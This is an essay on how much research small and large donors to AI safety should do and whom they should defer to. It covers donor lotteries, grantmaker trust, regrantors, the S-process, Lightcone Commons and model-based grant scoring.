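Suppose 40 hours of research give a donor a 10 per cent chance of finding a project that does 50 per cent more good per dollar than the one she would otherwise have funded. (The figures in this section are invented unless a source is named.) The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent of the gift. On a gift of $1,000, that is $50, or $1.25 an hour. On $1 million, it is $50,000, or $1,250 an hour.

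If 40 hours of research would make a donor's gift 5% more effective, and she values her time at $50 an hour, the research costs $2,000 and is worth doing for gifts above $40,000. The right hourly figure depends on what she would otherwise do. Someone who could work overtime and donate the pay should use her wage after tax, while someone who would have watched television can use a much lower number. The project team's time counts too. At the same $50 an hour, a team that spends ten hours answering a donor's questions uses $500 of staff time, which is half the gift if she then gives $1,000.

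Research that only makes her surer of a choice she would have made anyway is worth nothing for this gift, however interesting it was.

### How the answer moves

Take a donor who is choosing between two projects that look equally good to her. Let σ be the typical difference in value between them, as a share of what an average project is worth, and let r be the reliability of what her research would tell her, on the same scale from 0 to 1 that she used to shrink her estimates. If the differences follow a bell curve, research improves her gift on average by

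0.4 × σ × √r.

The 0.4 is roughly the average of a standard bell curve when every negative value counts as zero, as it does here because she can always stay with her original choice. The table shows the smallest gift that would justify 40 hours of investigation at $50 an hour.

| Typical difference between projects | Reliability 0.01 | Reliability 0.3 | Reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500,000 | $92,000 | $56,000 |
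| 50% | $100,000 | $18,000 | $11,000 |
| 100% | $50,000 | $9,200 | $5,600 |

A donor who picks from a shortlist that good evaluators have already screened probably belongs near the top left of the table. If nobody has screened the projects, her first few hours of research are likely to be her most useful. A donor who thinks a few projects are a hundred times better than the rest will find that the table understates the value of research, provided she could recognise one of those few.

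Research is worth less to a donor who already favours one project. Suppose she thinks it is 30 per cent better, but is as unsure as before about the size of the gap. In the middle case of the table, research now has only a 14 per cent chance of changing her choice, and improves the gift by 14 per cent on average when it does. The expected gain falls from 11 per cent to 2 per cent, and the smallest gift that justifies the research rises from $18,000 to about $105,000.

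But knowledge of the field also makes each hour of research more productive. The former legislative staffer could learn more about a placement programme from three calls than a newcomer would from a month of reading. In *A donor's biggest decision*, regrantorfan, an anonymous donor who has given away millions, counts some gifts they chose themselves among the best, but says these came after years of getting to know an area. Research is probably most useful to someone who knows the field well but knows very little about the particular project.

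### Donor lotteries

Small donors can use a donor lottery to avoid each doing the same research. They pay into one pot, and a draw picks one of them to direct all of it to charities. A donor who puts $5,000 into a $100,000 pot has a 5 per cent chance of winning. On average she directs 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,000, the same as if she had given directly. She only needs to do the research if she wins, so her expected research time falls from 40 hours to 0.05 × 40 = 2 hours.

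If she researched her own $5,000 gift for 40 hours, she would gain $250 in expected improvement and spend $2,000 worth of time. Through the lottery, she expects to gain the same $250 and spend $100 worth of time, which leaves her with a small net gain of $150, or 3 per cent of her gift. If she needs three hours to understand and enter the lottery, she loses that gain.

A winner may gain more than this, because charities and experts will spend more time advising her than they would a $5,000 donor. She can also invite proposals or pay for a new post, which the smaller donor can't.

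The researcher Carl Shulman developed the idea. In *Creating a donor-advised fund lottery* (2016), he proposed running lotteries through a donor-advised fund, an account whose owner recommends gifts to charities, because arranging one alone was too much trouble for a small donor. According to *Donor lotteries*, an entry on the EA Forum, Shulman and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, ran the first one in early 2017. Eighteen people contributed a total of $45,650. Tim Telleen-Lawton won, having contributed $5,050 for an 11 per cent chance.

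Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, later took over the lotteries, and its *Donor Lottery* explains the method. Each entrant held a range of numbers proportional in size to her donation. The winning number came from a public source of random numbers run by a US government institute, so anyone could check the draw. A benefactor guaranteed the size of the pot and held any unclaimed numbers. If donations exceeded the pot, the organisers opened a second pot of the same size, which kept everyone's odds fixed.

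The largest donor lottery pot was $2 million, in January 2023. The last draw, in January 2025, was for $200,000, and an anonymous donor won. Baka, Kuhn and Buonanno (2024) report in *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* that 21 donors contributed $108,577.65 to that draw, so the benefactor probably held a little under half the lottery numbers.

Giving What We Can then stopped running donor lotteries to concentrate on its pledge. Its *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) reports 16 lotteries since 2018, with $4.7 million in winnings, and early talks about handing the programme to another organisation. Lorenzo Buonanno suggested in December 2025 that interested donors could organise their own, as the first entrants had. Ten friends who each plan to give $5,000 need only an agreement, a random number and enough trust that the losers will pay to run one.

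A lottery makes little sense for a donor whose favourite project is small. A group with a budget of $50,000 would much rather have $10,000 for certain than a 10 per cent chance of $100,000. These lotteries also paid out only to registered charities, so a winner couldn't support an election campaign or help a talented acquaintance informally. The restriction on informal help matters most to donors with local knowledge, who have the best reason to choose for themselves.

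### The case against lotteries

*Donor lotteries aren't worth the effort* objects that a lottery assigns the job of evaluating projects by luck rather than skill. Its author would be surprised if a random member of the effective altruism movement could beat a professional fund manager after a 40-hour week of research. The author finds this more plausible after about 500 hours, but doubts that a pot of $100,000 to $200,000 justifies that much time. At $50 an hour, 500 hours cost $25,000, so the winner's choice would have to beat the fund's by 12.5 to 25 per cent to break even.

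One reply is that a winner who doubts her own judgement can give the whole pot to a fund. Apart from the time she spent deciding, she is then no worse off than if she had given to the fund in the first place. The critic accepts this but worries that winners will overrate their own judgement, and knows of no evidence that any of them have given the pot to a fund. There may be no evidence either way, since few recent winners have explained their choices.

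The commenter who defends lotteries argues that they save donors work, not that winners choose better. A donor who would follow the same strategy with ten times the money can take a 10 per cent chance of having that much, and do the work only if she wins. The commenter adds that roulette would do nearly as well, except that the casino takes a cut. On this argument, the other entrants' judgement hardly matters, because on average no money moves from her preferred charities to theirs. It would matter if she thought some of them would fund something harmful, and would do it more effectively with a large sum.

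A donor lottery also leaves most entrants with no reason to find out how any project works. If twenty people put $5,000 each into a pot, the field gets one person's judgement where it might have had twenty. How much the field loses depends on what the twenty would have done otherwise. If all of them would have investigated, the lottery saves 760 hours but the field loses nineteen independent views. If all of them would have copied the same grantmaker, the field gains the winner's view. A commenter on *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* found the case for entering convincing for a single donor but not for small donors in general, because it was unclear whether the money would be better spent.

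An entrant who wants the practice can keep back part of her budget and choose a project for it herself.

### Benefits that outlast the gift

The calculation so far treats each gift as the donor's last. Suppose she gives $10,000 a year for ten years, and what she learns in her first 40 hours of research loses a fifth of its value each year. The research gains her $500 on the first gift, less than the $2,000 her time is worth, but about $2,230 over all ten. If the knowledge loses half its value each year, the total is only about $1,000. In AI safety, facts about particular teams and AI models probably go out of date at close to the faster rate. Knowledge of how AI companies make release decisions, or of which grantmakers give straight answers, should last longer.

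Other people can use a donor's research if she publishes it. Dickens spent roughly 28 to 56 hours on the reviews in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* before giving away $40,000. If the research made his gifts 5 per cent more effective, it added $2,000 in value and took $1,400 to $2,800 worth of his time at $50 an hour, so he roughly broke even. If readers who together gave another $100,000 improved their gifts by 2 per cent, the benefit would double. Readers who copied a mistake would reduce it. Donor lottery winners were well placed to publish similar research, and several early winners did, but according to *Donor lotteries aren't worth the effort*, the last published report concerns the 2018–2019 lottery.

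The largest benefit of investigating projects may be a better choice of job. Someone who gives $1,000 a year might also be deciding where to work for the next ten years. If her work is worth $100,000 a year, and what she learns about projects leads her to a job where it is worth just 1 per cent more, the gain over ten years is $10,000. The same research would have to double the value of her donations over that period to be worth as much. Nanda thinks it reasonable to spend about 10 per cent of one's time in the long run on strategy and forming views, and more at the start, when choosing a career. He also thinks that trying to form views is good training that helps people think more clearly and makes them harder to con, even if the views are poor.

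### The strain of having to have a view

Nanda has also described how this attempt left him anxious and stuck, and almost made him give up on the field. As he entered it, people told him that he needed an inside view of AI safety. He took this to mean that he had to work out by himself whether the problem was real and which research was best, and that it was shameful to work on something because smarter people endorsed it. He thought he had to finish before he graduated, even though the experts disagreed with one another and so most of them must have been wrong.

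Nanda recovered by taking a year out for three internships, after realising he could still go into finance if they went badly. It also helped to hear from a researcher at OpenAI who had started without clear views and formed them gradually while working. Nanda now says that nobody has to form an inside view, and that a person may be bad at it or find it too stressful. He happily defers on biosecurity to people such as Gregory Lewis, who wrote the defence of modesty.

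This is one person's account, and he was choosing a career, which is harder to reverse than a gift. But a donor can freeze in the same way, and may then give nothing. If research would improve her gift by 5 per cent, she still does more good by skipping it when feeling obliged to do it creates more than about a 5 per cent chance that she never gives.

Nanda would spend at most 5 per cent of his effort on forming views to improve the community's thinking. He cares more about forming them to stay motivated and do better research, but only motivation applies to most donors. Some people stop giving to work they don't understand, while others are content to give to a fund for decades.

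### Published advice on how long to spend

Zvi tells people giving an amount that is substantial to them to do research in proportion to it. He warns small donors, and anyone who might otherwise end up not giving at all, against doing more research than is worth their time.

Zvi's measure, whether a donation is "substantial to them," differs from the one in the calculation. A student may find $1,000 a sacrifice but gain only $50 from 40 hours of research, while a billionaire who may hardly notice $1 million should expect to gain $50,000 from the same 40 hours. Zvi's measure works better as a guide to how much people will mind getting it wrong. It can agree with the calculation when a student's time is worth little, but a rich donor who follows it literally will investigate too little.

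AISafety.com, a website that directs people to ways of helping with AI safety, bases its donation advice on how much time a donor has. For gifts of up to $1,000, its *Donation guide* (2025) recommends a fund or a donor lottery to anyone with five minutes to an hour. According to the guide, donors with 1 to 50 hours might find a good project themselves, or can let someone they trust choose. It suggests that people with an ongoing commitment read about the problem, join the community and discuss research with its authors, and that those who make it a major focus consider funding their own work on the problem.

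The upper end of this is hard to defend as advice about a single gift. Fifty hours at $50 an hour cost $2,500. Even if a donor with $1,000 were certain to find a better project, that project would have to do three and a half times as much good as her first choice to make the search worthwhile. The guide argues that large grantmakers have less time per dollar and so miss things. That can justify the hours for someone who will give repeatedly, tell larger donors what she finds, or end up working in the field.

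The anonymous donor is blunter about small sums, having seen young donors agonise over how to split $500 among 20 funds and charities. At a 5 per cent gain, that decision is worth $25, or half an hour of work. The same donor thinks people with useful but badly paid jobs should put their effort into the job. For large gifts, the donor advises having a professional assess most of the money, much as anyone can cook dinner but a meal for a thousand people needs a caterer. This fits the calculation, because a gift of $1 million justifies a lot of research, but the giver doesn't have to do it herself. The expected gain of $50,000 would pay for several months of somebody else's time.

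AISafety.info's *How can I provide significant financial support to AI alignment?* likewise recommends giving through grantmakers as the simplest option, but says that people with time can sometimes do better by forming inside views and talking regularly to different parts of the field. The site quotes a donor who took each approach. Søren Elverlin took the time to understand what individual researchers were trying to do and funded several small projects directly. Robin Green, who had a full-time job and no expertise, read about the people running the Long-Term Future Fund, thought their decisions were reasonable, and donated through them. Green still did some research, but only had to assess the managers rather than each grant they would make.

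## Whom should a donor trust, and through what arrangement?

Green trusted the Long-Term Future Fund because its managers' decisions seemed reasonable, but a donor with no expertise can easily mistake a well-explained bad decision for a good one. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice who can't check experts' claims herself can choose between two people who claim to be experts and contradict each other. Goldman thinks she can still look at five kinds of evidence: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

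### Judging a grantmaker from outside

A novice often can't assess an expert's argument directly because she can't check its premises. Goldman suggests watching how the experts respond to each other. If one answers the other's objections while the other only repeats himself, that is some evidence for the first. Goldman is warier of treating speed and polish as signs of expertise. Grantmakers seldom argue in public, but a donor can arrange something similar. The donor with the agent tests could tell a grantmaker who supports the team that earlier tests finished too late to matter, and see whether the grantmaker addresses the delay.

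Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman points out that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's opinion if they would have believed him whether he was right or wrong. To use invented figures, suppose a second grantmaker endorses 90 per cent of the good projects that a first one likes and 80 per cent of the bad ones. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that a project is good by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, so an even chance rises only to 53 per cent. If she endorsed just 30 per cent of the bad ones, it would rise to 75 per cent. Donors can rarely tell from funders' published reasons which case applies. The Long Term Future Fund (2019) justified one grant by saying that several people it trusted had recommended the applicant, and another by citing a good impression from an academic it trusted. Those people may have known the work well, but a reader can't tell.

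Nobody licenses AI safety grantmakers, so a donor cannot rely on a license as a patient choosing a surgeon can. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guesses that the world has 30 to 60 such grantmakers, so most people able to vouch for one are colleagues. A doctorate in machine learning is a reasonable credential for judging whether a monitor will work but a poor one for judging a lobbying campaign.

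Conflicts of interest are easier to check. Grantmakers don't usually profit from approving a grant, but they have friends, former employers and colleagues among the applicants. Some disclose these ties. When Lauren Mangla granted $50,000 of other people's money to Lightcone Infrastructure, she noted that her employer was working with it on new projects. A donor who reads that can ask someone else about Lightcone and still trust Mangla on her other grants.

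Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens on time. Hazell, a grantmaker himself, says that organisations like Coefficient Giving have a strong record of starting groups and careers that would not otherwise have existed. That is evidence that they can spot capable founders, though a group may also grow because a large funder keeps paying for it. The later steps in a theory of change have no comparable outcome for a donor to check. Because anyone can produce a list of successes, a donor should ask for every grant a grantmaker made in one year and what the grantmaker expected of each at the time.

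### The complaint that funders judge informally

Jason Green-Lowe thinks AI safety funders give outsiders almost nothing to check. He has a personal stake, because he led the Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group that closed in 2025 after failing to win enough support from those funders. His complaint is mainly about AI governance, the work on laws, policies and institutions for AI.

He had previously run grant competitions for homelessness services, where a written rubric set out how applicants earned points. A housing programme could get up to eight points for providing all the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever couldn't be counted, and everyone could see the results. He found nothing like this at the five large AI safety funders he looked at. In its rejection email, Open Philanthropy (now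 Coefficient Giving) praised his group's policy thinking but doubted its political skills and lobbying record. The email contained no scores, and by his reading it touched on at most half of the funder's six published criteria. Longview told him only that it knew of more promising projects than its donors could fund.

Green-Lowe argues that without written criteria, even grantmakers themselves can't tell whether they are following their principles or funding what they happen to like. He suspects that many of them like research because they used to do it. He reviewed the careers of the five funders' AI safety staff and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation.

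Green-Lowe sent the funders a draft and also reports what their staff had told him. One grantmaker feared that scoring a group on its meetings with Congress would lead it to hold pointless ones. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any fund that works well has formal criteria, and said the fund deliberately employs people with different principles. However, the fund does score applications. One manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, others may add their scores, and the fund makes the grant if the average exceeds a threshold, which was 2.9 when the fund described the process. Green-Lowe replies that a single overall score still doesn't show the reasons behind it.

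Another manager once suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 of them. He later decided that such estimates are too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly have to use qualitative judgement. Green-Lowe thinks a rough number with honest error bars is better than no number. He says that grantmakers who can't estimate even the order of magnitude don't know enough to choose between individual projects.

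A lack of staff may be part of the problem. In an earlier discussion, Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, said that his team had been held back by a shortage of grantmakers, partly because it struggled to hire them. He also said the team had found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding.

Green-Lowe's evidence shows that funders explained their decisions badly, but not that the decisions were bad, since a short rejection email reveals little about how they were made. His remedy, published criteria, has a mixed record. NIH reviewers score applications against written criteria and still disagree about which of the good ones are best. But published criteria would help a donor who wants to defer, because she could see whether a funder shares her goals. Until funders publish them, she can ask a grantmaker about the last project he nearly funded and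 why he turned it down.

### What each arrangement leaves the donor to judge

A donor who has decided to defer can do so in several ways, each of which spares her some judgements but leaves her to make others.

| Arrangement | What she still has to judge | How it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fund chosen for its thesis | Whether the thesis is right and the grants follow it | The managers share their mistakes with other funds |
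| A regrantor chosen for taste | Whether this person's judgement is good where they will use it | The regrantor gives outside the area they know |
| A trusted friend | Whether the friend knows the subject | She mistakes honesty for skill |
| An evaluator's public list | Whether it is current and fits her aims | Readers fund groups that no longer need it |
| A direct gift | Everything | Her own optimism |

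A donor can fairly easily check whether a small fund's grants fit its thesis. Longview runs a public fund that made only six grants in 2025, to groups working on AI policy in the United States and Europe, US-China discussions about AI and arms control, and testing what AI systems can do. A donor could read about all six in an evening and ask whether they are what she would have expected from the fund's description.

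After twenty years of friendship, a donor knows whether her friend is honest and whether they want the same things, which are the hardest facts to learn about a stranger. But she may have no evidence that he can judge a research proposal. He is more useful for finding her an adviser or telling her when she is being flattered.

Public lists go out of date. Zvi compiled his 2025 guide from what he learned in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 and 2025 rounds, and added some groups that had applied to neither. In December 2026, he said he had not had time to update it (Zvi, 2026). A reader who still uses the old list should at least ask a group what it would do with more money.

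### What regrantors did with $2 million

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists every grant its regrantors have made, often with their reasons. So far, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million. In the cycle from April 2025 to June 2026, they made 146 grants worth $2.0 million. About half of these were for roughly $5,000 or less, amounts a large foundation would rarely process. One paid for a student's trip to present his work at a conference. But four grants of $100,000 or more made up about a quarter of the cycle's spending.

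The reasons for these grants show that a donor who delegates to a person can benefit from facts she would have missed from a distance. Nanda gave $60,000 to a fellowship for people who blog about AI, explaining that it had fallen into a gap between existing funders, so he didn't have to worry that better-informed people had already rejected it. Gavin Leech gave $97,000 towards a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI, and could confirm from what he knew of the film-makers that their methods cost far less than traditional production.

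Other regrantors also deferred to people they trusted. Joel Becker, who gave $150,000 to a new research group in Sydney, said colleagues had very heavily influenced his view of it. Thomas Larsen backed a project on how AI systems should deal with agents they can't communicate with, partly because several people he trusted spoke well of the team. A donor who relies on either man's judgment is therefore partly relying on people she may never have heard of. This may be fine, and both men were open about it.

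Regrantors also change their minds about what to fund. Marius Hobbhahn had meant to support individuals who study scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own aims and hides them. He then gave $25,000, about half of what he had left, to Lightcone Infrastructure, largely because he values its conference venue. He may have been right, but a donor who chose him for his knowledge of scheming would have been relying on his judgement about something else.

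Forethought, which studies how the world should handle the arrival of AI far beyond human ability, received the most money. Five regrantors gave it $365,000, about 18 per cent of the cycle's spending. Ethan Perez said its work had shaped his own safety research, which is first-hand evidence. Nanda had asked it to apply. But all five gave in the same month, on a site that publishes each regrantor's comments, so a donor should not assume they decided independently.

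### Should AI company staff give through funds?

The person who warned charities against pitching to Anthropic's staff would prefer that charities pitch to fund managers instead. The staff work very long hours, and could then simply choose a fund whose thesis they agree with.

A critic replied that this would limit both the harm and the good. There are few funds, they hold similar views, and the AI funds in particular seem to coordinate closely. If most of the new money goes through them, a few dozen people will decide how to spend it. The critic expected less fraud, but also less experimentation and fewer grants that go against the consensus. They preferred something like the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme, which let many people choose grants themselves.

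The critic works mainly on animal welfare and gave no figures for the AI funds, but some evidence supports the claim. Caleb Parikh heads the Long-Term Future Fund and also runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), so a donor who splits her money between the two may not get the second opinion she wants.

Others in the discussion defended funds, or at least doubted the alternative. One funder, who had almost received a grant through the FTX programme, guessed that it wasted a lot of money too, though he wanted to see more experiments like it. Another commenter noted that FTX had hired people to run its grantmaking, whereas most Anthropic employees have neither the time nor the expertise to set that up. The critic accepted these difficulties and said that giving through funds would be much more attractive if there were many with independent theses, and that perhaps people should start some.

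So the two sides disagree more about the existing funds than about funds in general. An outsider could test how alike these funds are by asking several of them to rank the same twenty applications. If the rankings nearly match, an employee loses little by choosing one fund, but to add variety she would have to give part of her money outside these funds.

### How the S-process works

A third option is to let evaluators who disagree spend money side by side. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does this with its S-process, which works as follows:

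1. For each applicant, an evaluator draws a curve that shows how much good she thinks the next dollar would do, depending on how much the applicant has already received.
2. Each funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, to show how much he values sending the next dollar through each of them.
3. A program simulates the evaluators taking turns. At each turn, an evaluator gives a small sum to the applicant whose next dollar she values most, taking into account what everyone has given so far.
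4. The evaluators look at the result, vote on what to discuss, argue, and redraw their curves.
5. After the last meeting the curves are final, and the program produces the recommended grants. In at least one round, funders could then make last adjustments.

Suppose a funder trusts two evaluators, Ana and Ben, with $100,000 each. The agent tests, the monitors and the advisers in legislators' offices have all applied for money. Ana loves the tests. Ben values them at zero because he thinks they would only give people false reassurance. Apart from that zero, the value each evaluator places on a project falls by 1 for every $10,000 the project receives from either of them.

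| Project | Ana's value for the first dollar | Ben's value for the first dollar | Ana gives | Ben gives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tests | 10 | 0 | $90,000 | $0 | $90,000 |
| Monitors | 7 | 9 | $0 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Advisers | 5 | 6 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |

Ana starts by giving to the tests and Ben to the monitors. Once each has given $30,000, the next dollar to the monitors is worth 6 to Ben, the same as a dollar to the advisers, so he begins to divide his money equally between them. Ana keeps giving to the tests until she has given them $70,000. By then the advisers have $20,000 from Ben, and the next dollar is worth 3 to her whether it goes to the tests or the advisers. From then on, each donor gives two-thirds of their remaining money to their favourite and a third to the advisers.

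The tests receive the largest grant, although one of the two evaluators thinks they are worthless. If a committee had averaged the evaluators' scores for the first dollar and given $100,000 to each of the top two projects, it would have funded the monitors (8) and the advisers (5.5) but not the tests (5).

The evaluators don't have to spend everything. If both thought a dollar saved for the next round was worth 3, Ana would stop after $70,000 and Ben after $90,000. The remaining $40,000 would go back to the funder, and no project would get money that either of them considered better saved.

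Taking turns also stops each evaluator from waiting for the other to pay. Suppose Ben could hide his views until Ana had spent all her money. She would give $60,000 to the tests, $30,000 to the monitors and $10,000 to the advisers. He could then bring the monitors up to $85,000 and the advisers up to $55,000. By going last, he would have moved $30,000 from her favourite project to the two he likes. An evaluator could try something similar in the S-process by drawing false curves. Zvi, who has been an evaluator in four of the fund's rounds, says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the process somewhat, but only in ways the others would notice.

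The process also lets the most optimistic evaluator decide whether a project gets funded, just as the most optimistic donor does in the unilateralist's curse. If Ben is right that the tests do harm, neither a zero nor a negative score from him would prevent it. He can only try to persuade Ana, or persuade the funder to send less money through her. The discussions between simulations therefore matter more for projects that could backfire than for those that could simply fail.

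### From the Survival and Flourishing Fund to Lightcone Commons

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $10 million to $20 million in its 2025 round, but its evaluators recommended $34.33 million, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

Zvi reports that by 2026 the evaluators faced more than 200 applications, even after a filter removed those without an initial endorsement. The fund asks evaluators for about 30 hours, or less than nine minutes per application. He regularly spends more than that, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time. He thought the process was clearly breaking down, although the applications were much better than before and his overall opinion of the process remains favourable.

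Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure and helped build the fund's software, launched Lightcone Commons in 2026 to open the process to more donors. Any funder who gives at least $100,000 a year can join, see the applications and almost all the evaluations, and leave before committing money. Evaluators can stick to the subjects they know, so nobody has to read 200 applications. They don't have to attend meetings, although Habryka expects funders to send less money through evaluators who never discuss anything.

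Each evaluator submits a funding order showing how she would allocate the money if she were the only donor. A funder can rank projects in the same way, rank evaluators, or mix the two. When several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a funder with $3 million would, on its own, give a project up to $100,000, and a funder with $1 million would give it up to $150,000. The larger funder pays $75,000 of the first $100,000 and the smaller one pays $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

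Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others matched it, and Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. Two anonymous donors promised at least $5 million between them, and the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund about $2 million each. Telleen-Lawton, who won the first donor lottery, put in about $200,000. Applications closed on 23 August, with recommendations due about two months later. Lightcone Commons has since announced in *The commons without the tragedy* that the round's grants are final, and has published a report on them. It will be years before anyone can compare those grants with what the same funders would have done separately.

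Funders pay a fee of 5 per cent on top of their grants, with 3 per cent going to the platform and 2 per cent to the evaluators whose advice they follow. On a gift of $100,000, the fee is $5,000, or 100 hours at the $50 an hour used earlier. Habryka thinks a funder who brings her own evaluator needs only two or three hours for a round. A funder who has to choose among evaluators she doesn't know should allow about ten hours to read their evaluations and watch recordings of their debates. One who wants to pick projects herself should allow about fifty. For someone who would otherwise have spent fifty hours working alone, the time saved isn't enough to justify the fee. The platform also has to lead her to better grants, or handle contracts and checks that she needs.

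The 2 per cent gives evaluators a reason to do the work, but also to be persuasive. An evaluator earns the same whether her recommendations succeed or fail, unless funders learn of the failures and stop using her. The first group of evaluators includes Zvi, Parikh, Yudkowsky, his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, and Habryka himself, whose own organisation often seeks money from the same donors. Habryka is open about all of this, and a funder can leave him out of her order. But before she counts the evaluators' opinions as separate, she should consider that some of them have worked together for years.

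Lightcone's staff rate every application from one to five stars before the evaluators see it. A reader of the announcement asked whether these ratings would influence which projects get funded. They could, unless evaluators write down their own first impressions before looking at the stars.

A funder can move some money faster than the funding rounds do by giving a direct grantor, much like a regrantor, a budget to spend immediately. If she gives a project $10,000 and the next round also funds it, the first $10,000 of that grant goes back into her budget. If the round doesn't fund it, her budget isn't repaid. This lets a grantor promise a team money before anybody else has looked at its project. Over time, it also produces a record of which grantors' early picks the evaluators later endorsed, though this record measures only agreement with the evaluators, who could all be wrong.

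The arrangements can also be combined. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* invites applications to a themed fund sponsored by the organisation Ought, and each application also enters the general round. A donor who agrees with the fund's thesis can support it, and other funders may still pay for projects it declines.

### Deferring to a model

AI tools already help with this work. Zvi says that better tools, including AI, helped a lot in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and that easy gains remained. Lightcone Commons gives its evaluators a budget to spend on language models as they see fit. It also tags each application with a score from Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. In both cases a person still sets the priorities.

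Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, runs his own grants programme. According to ACX Grants (2025), it received 654 applications that year and funded 42. He turned down some good ideas because he couldn't evaluate them in enough depth to feel comfortable. In October 2026 he said he was working on modelling, and perhaps one day automating, parts of AI grantmaking. He asked people who know the field to complete a survey, weighting about 80 possible AI safety accomplishments by how much they value each one.

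Two donors can agree on every probability and still fund different projects because they give the outcomes different weights. Suppose one project has a 10 per cent chance of getting a company to delay a dangerous release, and another has a 50 per cent chance of training twenty researchers. A donor who values the delay at 100 and the researchers at 10 scores the projects 10 and 5, and funds the first. A donor who values the delay at 40 and the researchers at 20 scores them 4 and 10, and funds the second. A model can do this arithmetic for 654 applications, but the ranking depends on whose weights it uses.

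To separate real differences in outlook from noise, Alexander also asked people to take a second version of the survey, in which they predict how he would answer the first. Suppose two people give a new safety law weights of 80 and 20 in the first survey. If both predict that Alexander would say 50, they can probably use the scale consistently, and the gap between their own answers reflects a disagreement about the law. If their predictions are just as far apart as their answers, some of the original gap may come from difficulty putting numbers on such things, or one of them may not know Alexander's views very well.

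A donor who follows such a model is still deferring to people. Somebody chose the 80 accomplishments, and a project gets no credit for achieving anything else. The survey's respondents supplied the weights. If a language model then estimates how likely each project is to succeed, she is also relying on what it learned in training about similar projects.

Goldman's five kinds of evidence give strange results when applied to a language model. A model can write equally fluent arguments for and against funding a project, so fluency is even weaker evidence than it is with people. Ten runs of one model that all recommend the same grant are closer to one opinion than to ten. Credentials are little help, since a high score on a mathematics test doesn't show that a model can judge a lobbying group. The company that trained the model may also have an interest in the answer, for example if the applicant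 campaigns against AI companies. A donor can partly check for this by replacing the company's name in the application with a rival's and seeing whether the model rates the application differently.

A model's track record is easier to check than a grantmaker's. A model can score a thousand old applications in a day, so a donor could compare its scores with how the projects turned out and learn more about its reliability than she will ever know about most grantmakers'. The test is only fair if the results weren't in the model's training data, which rules out well-known grants and favours recent ones. Like a grantmaker's record, it also covers only early results, such as papers and jobs. And once applicants know that a model reads their proposals, they will write for it, so its record on applications written for humans may be a poor guide to how well it judges new ones.
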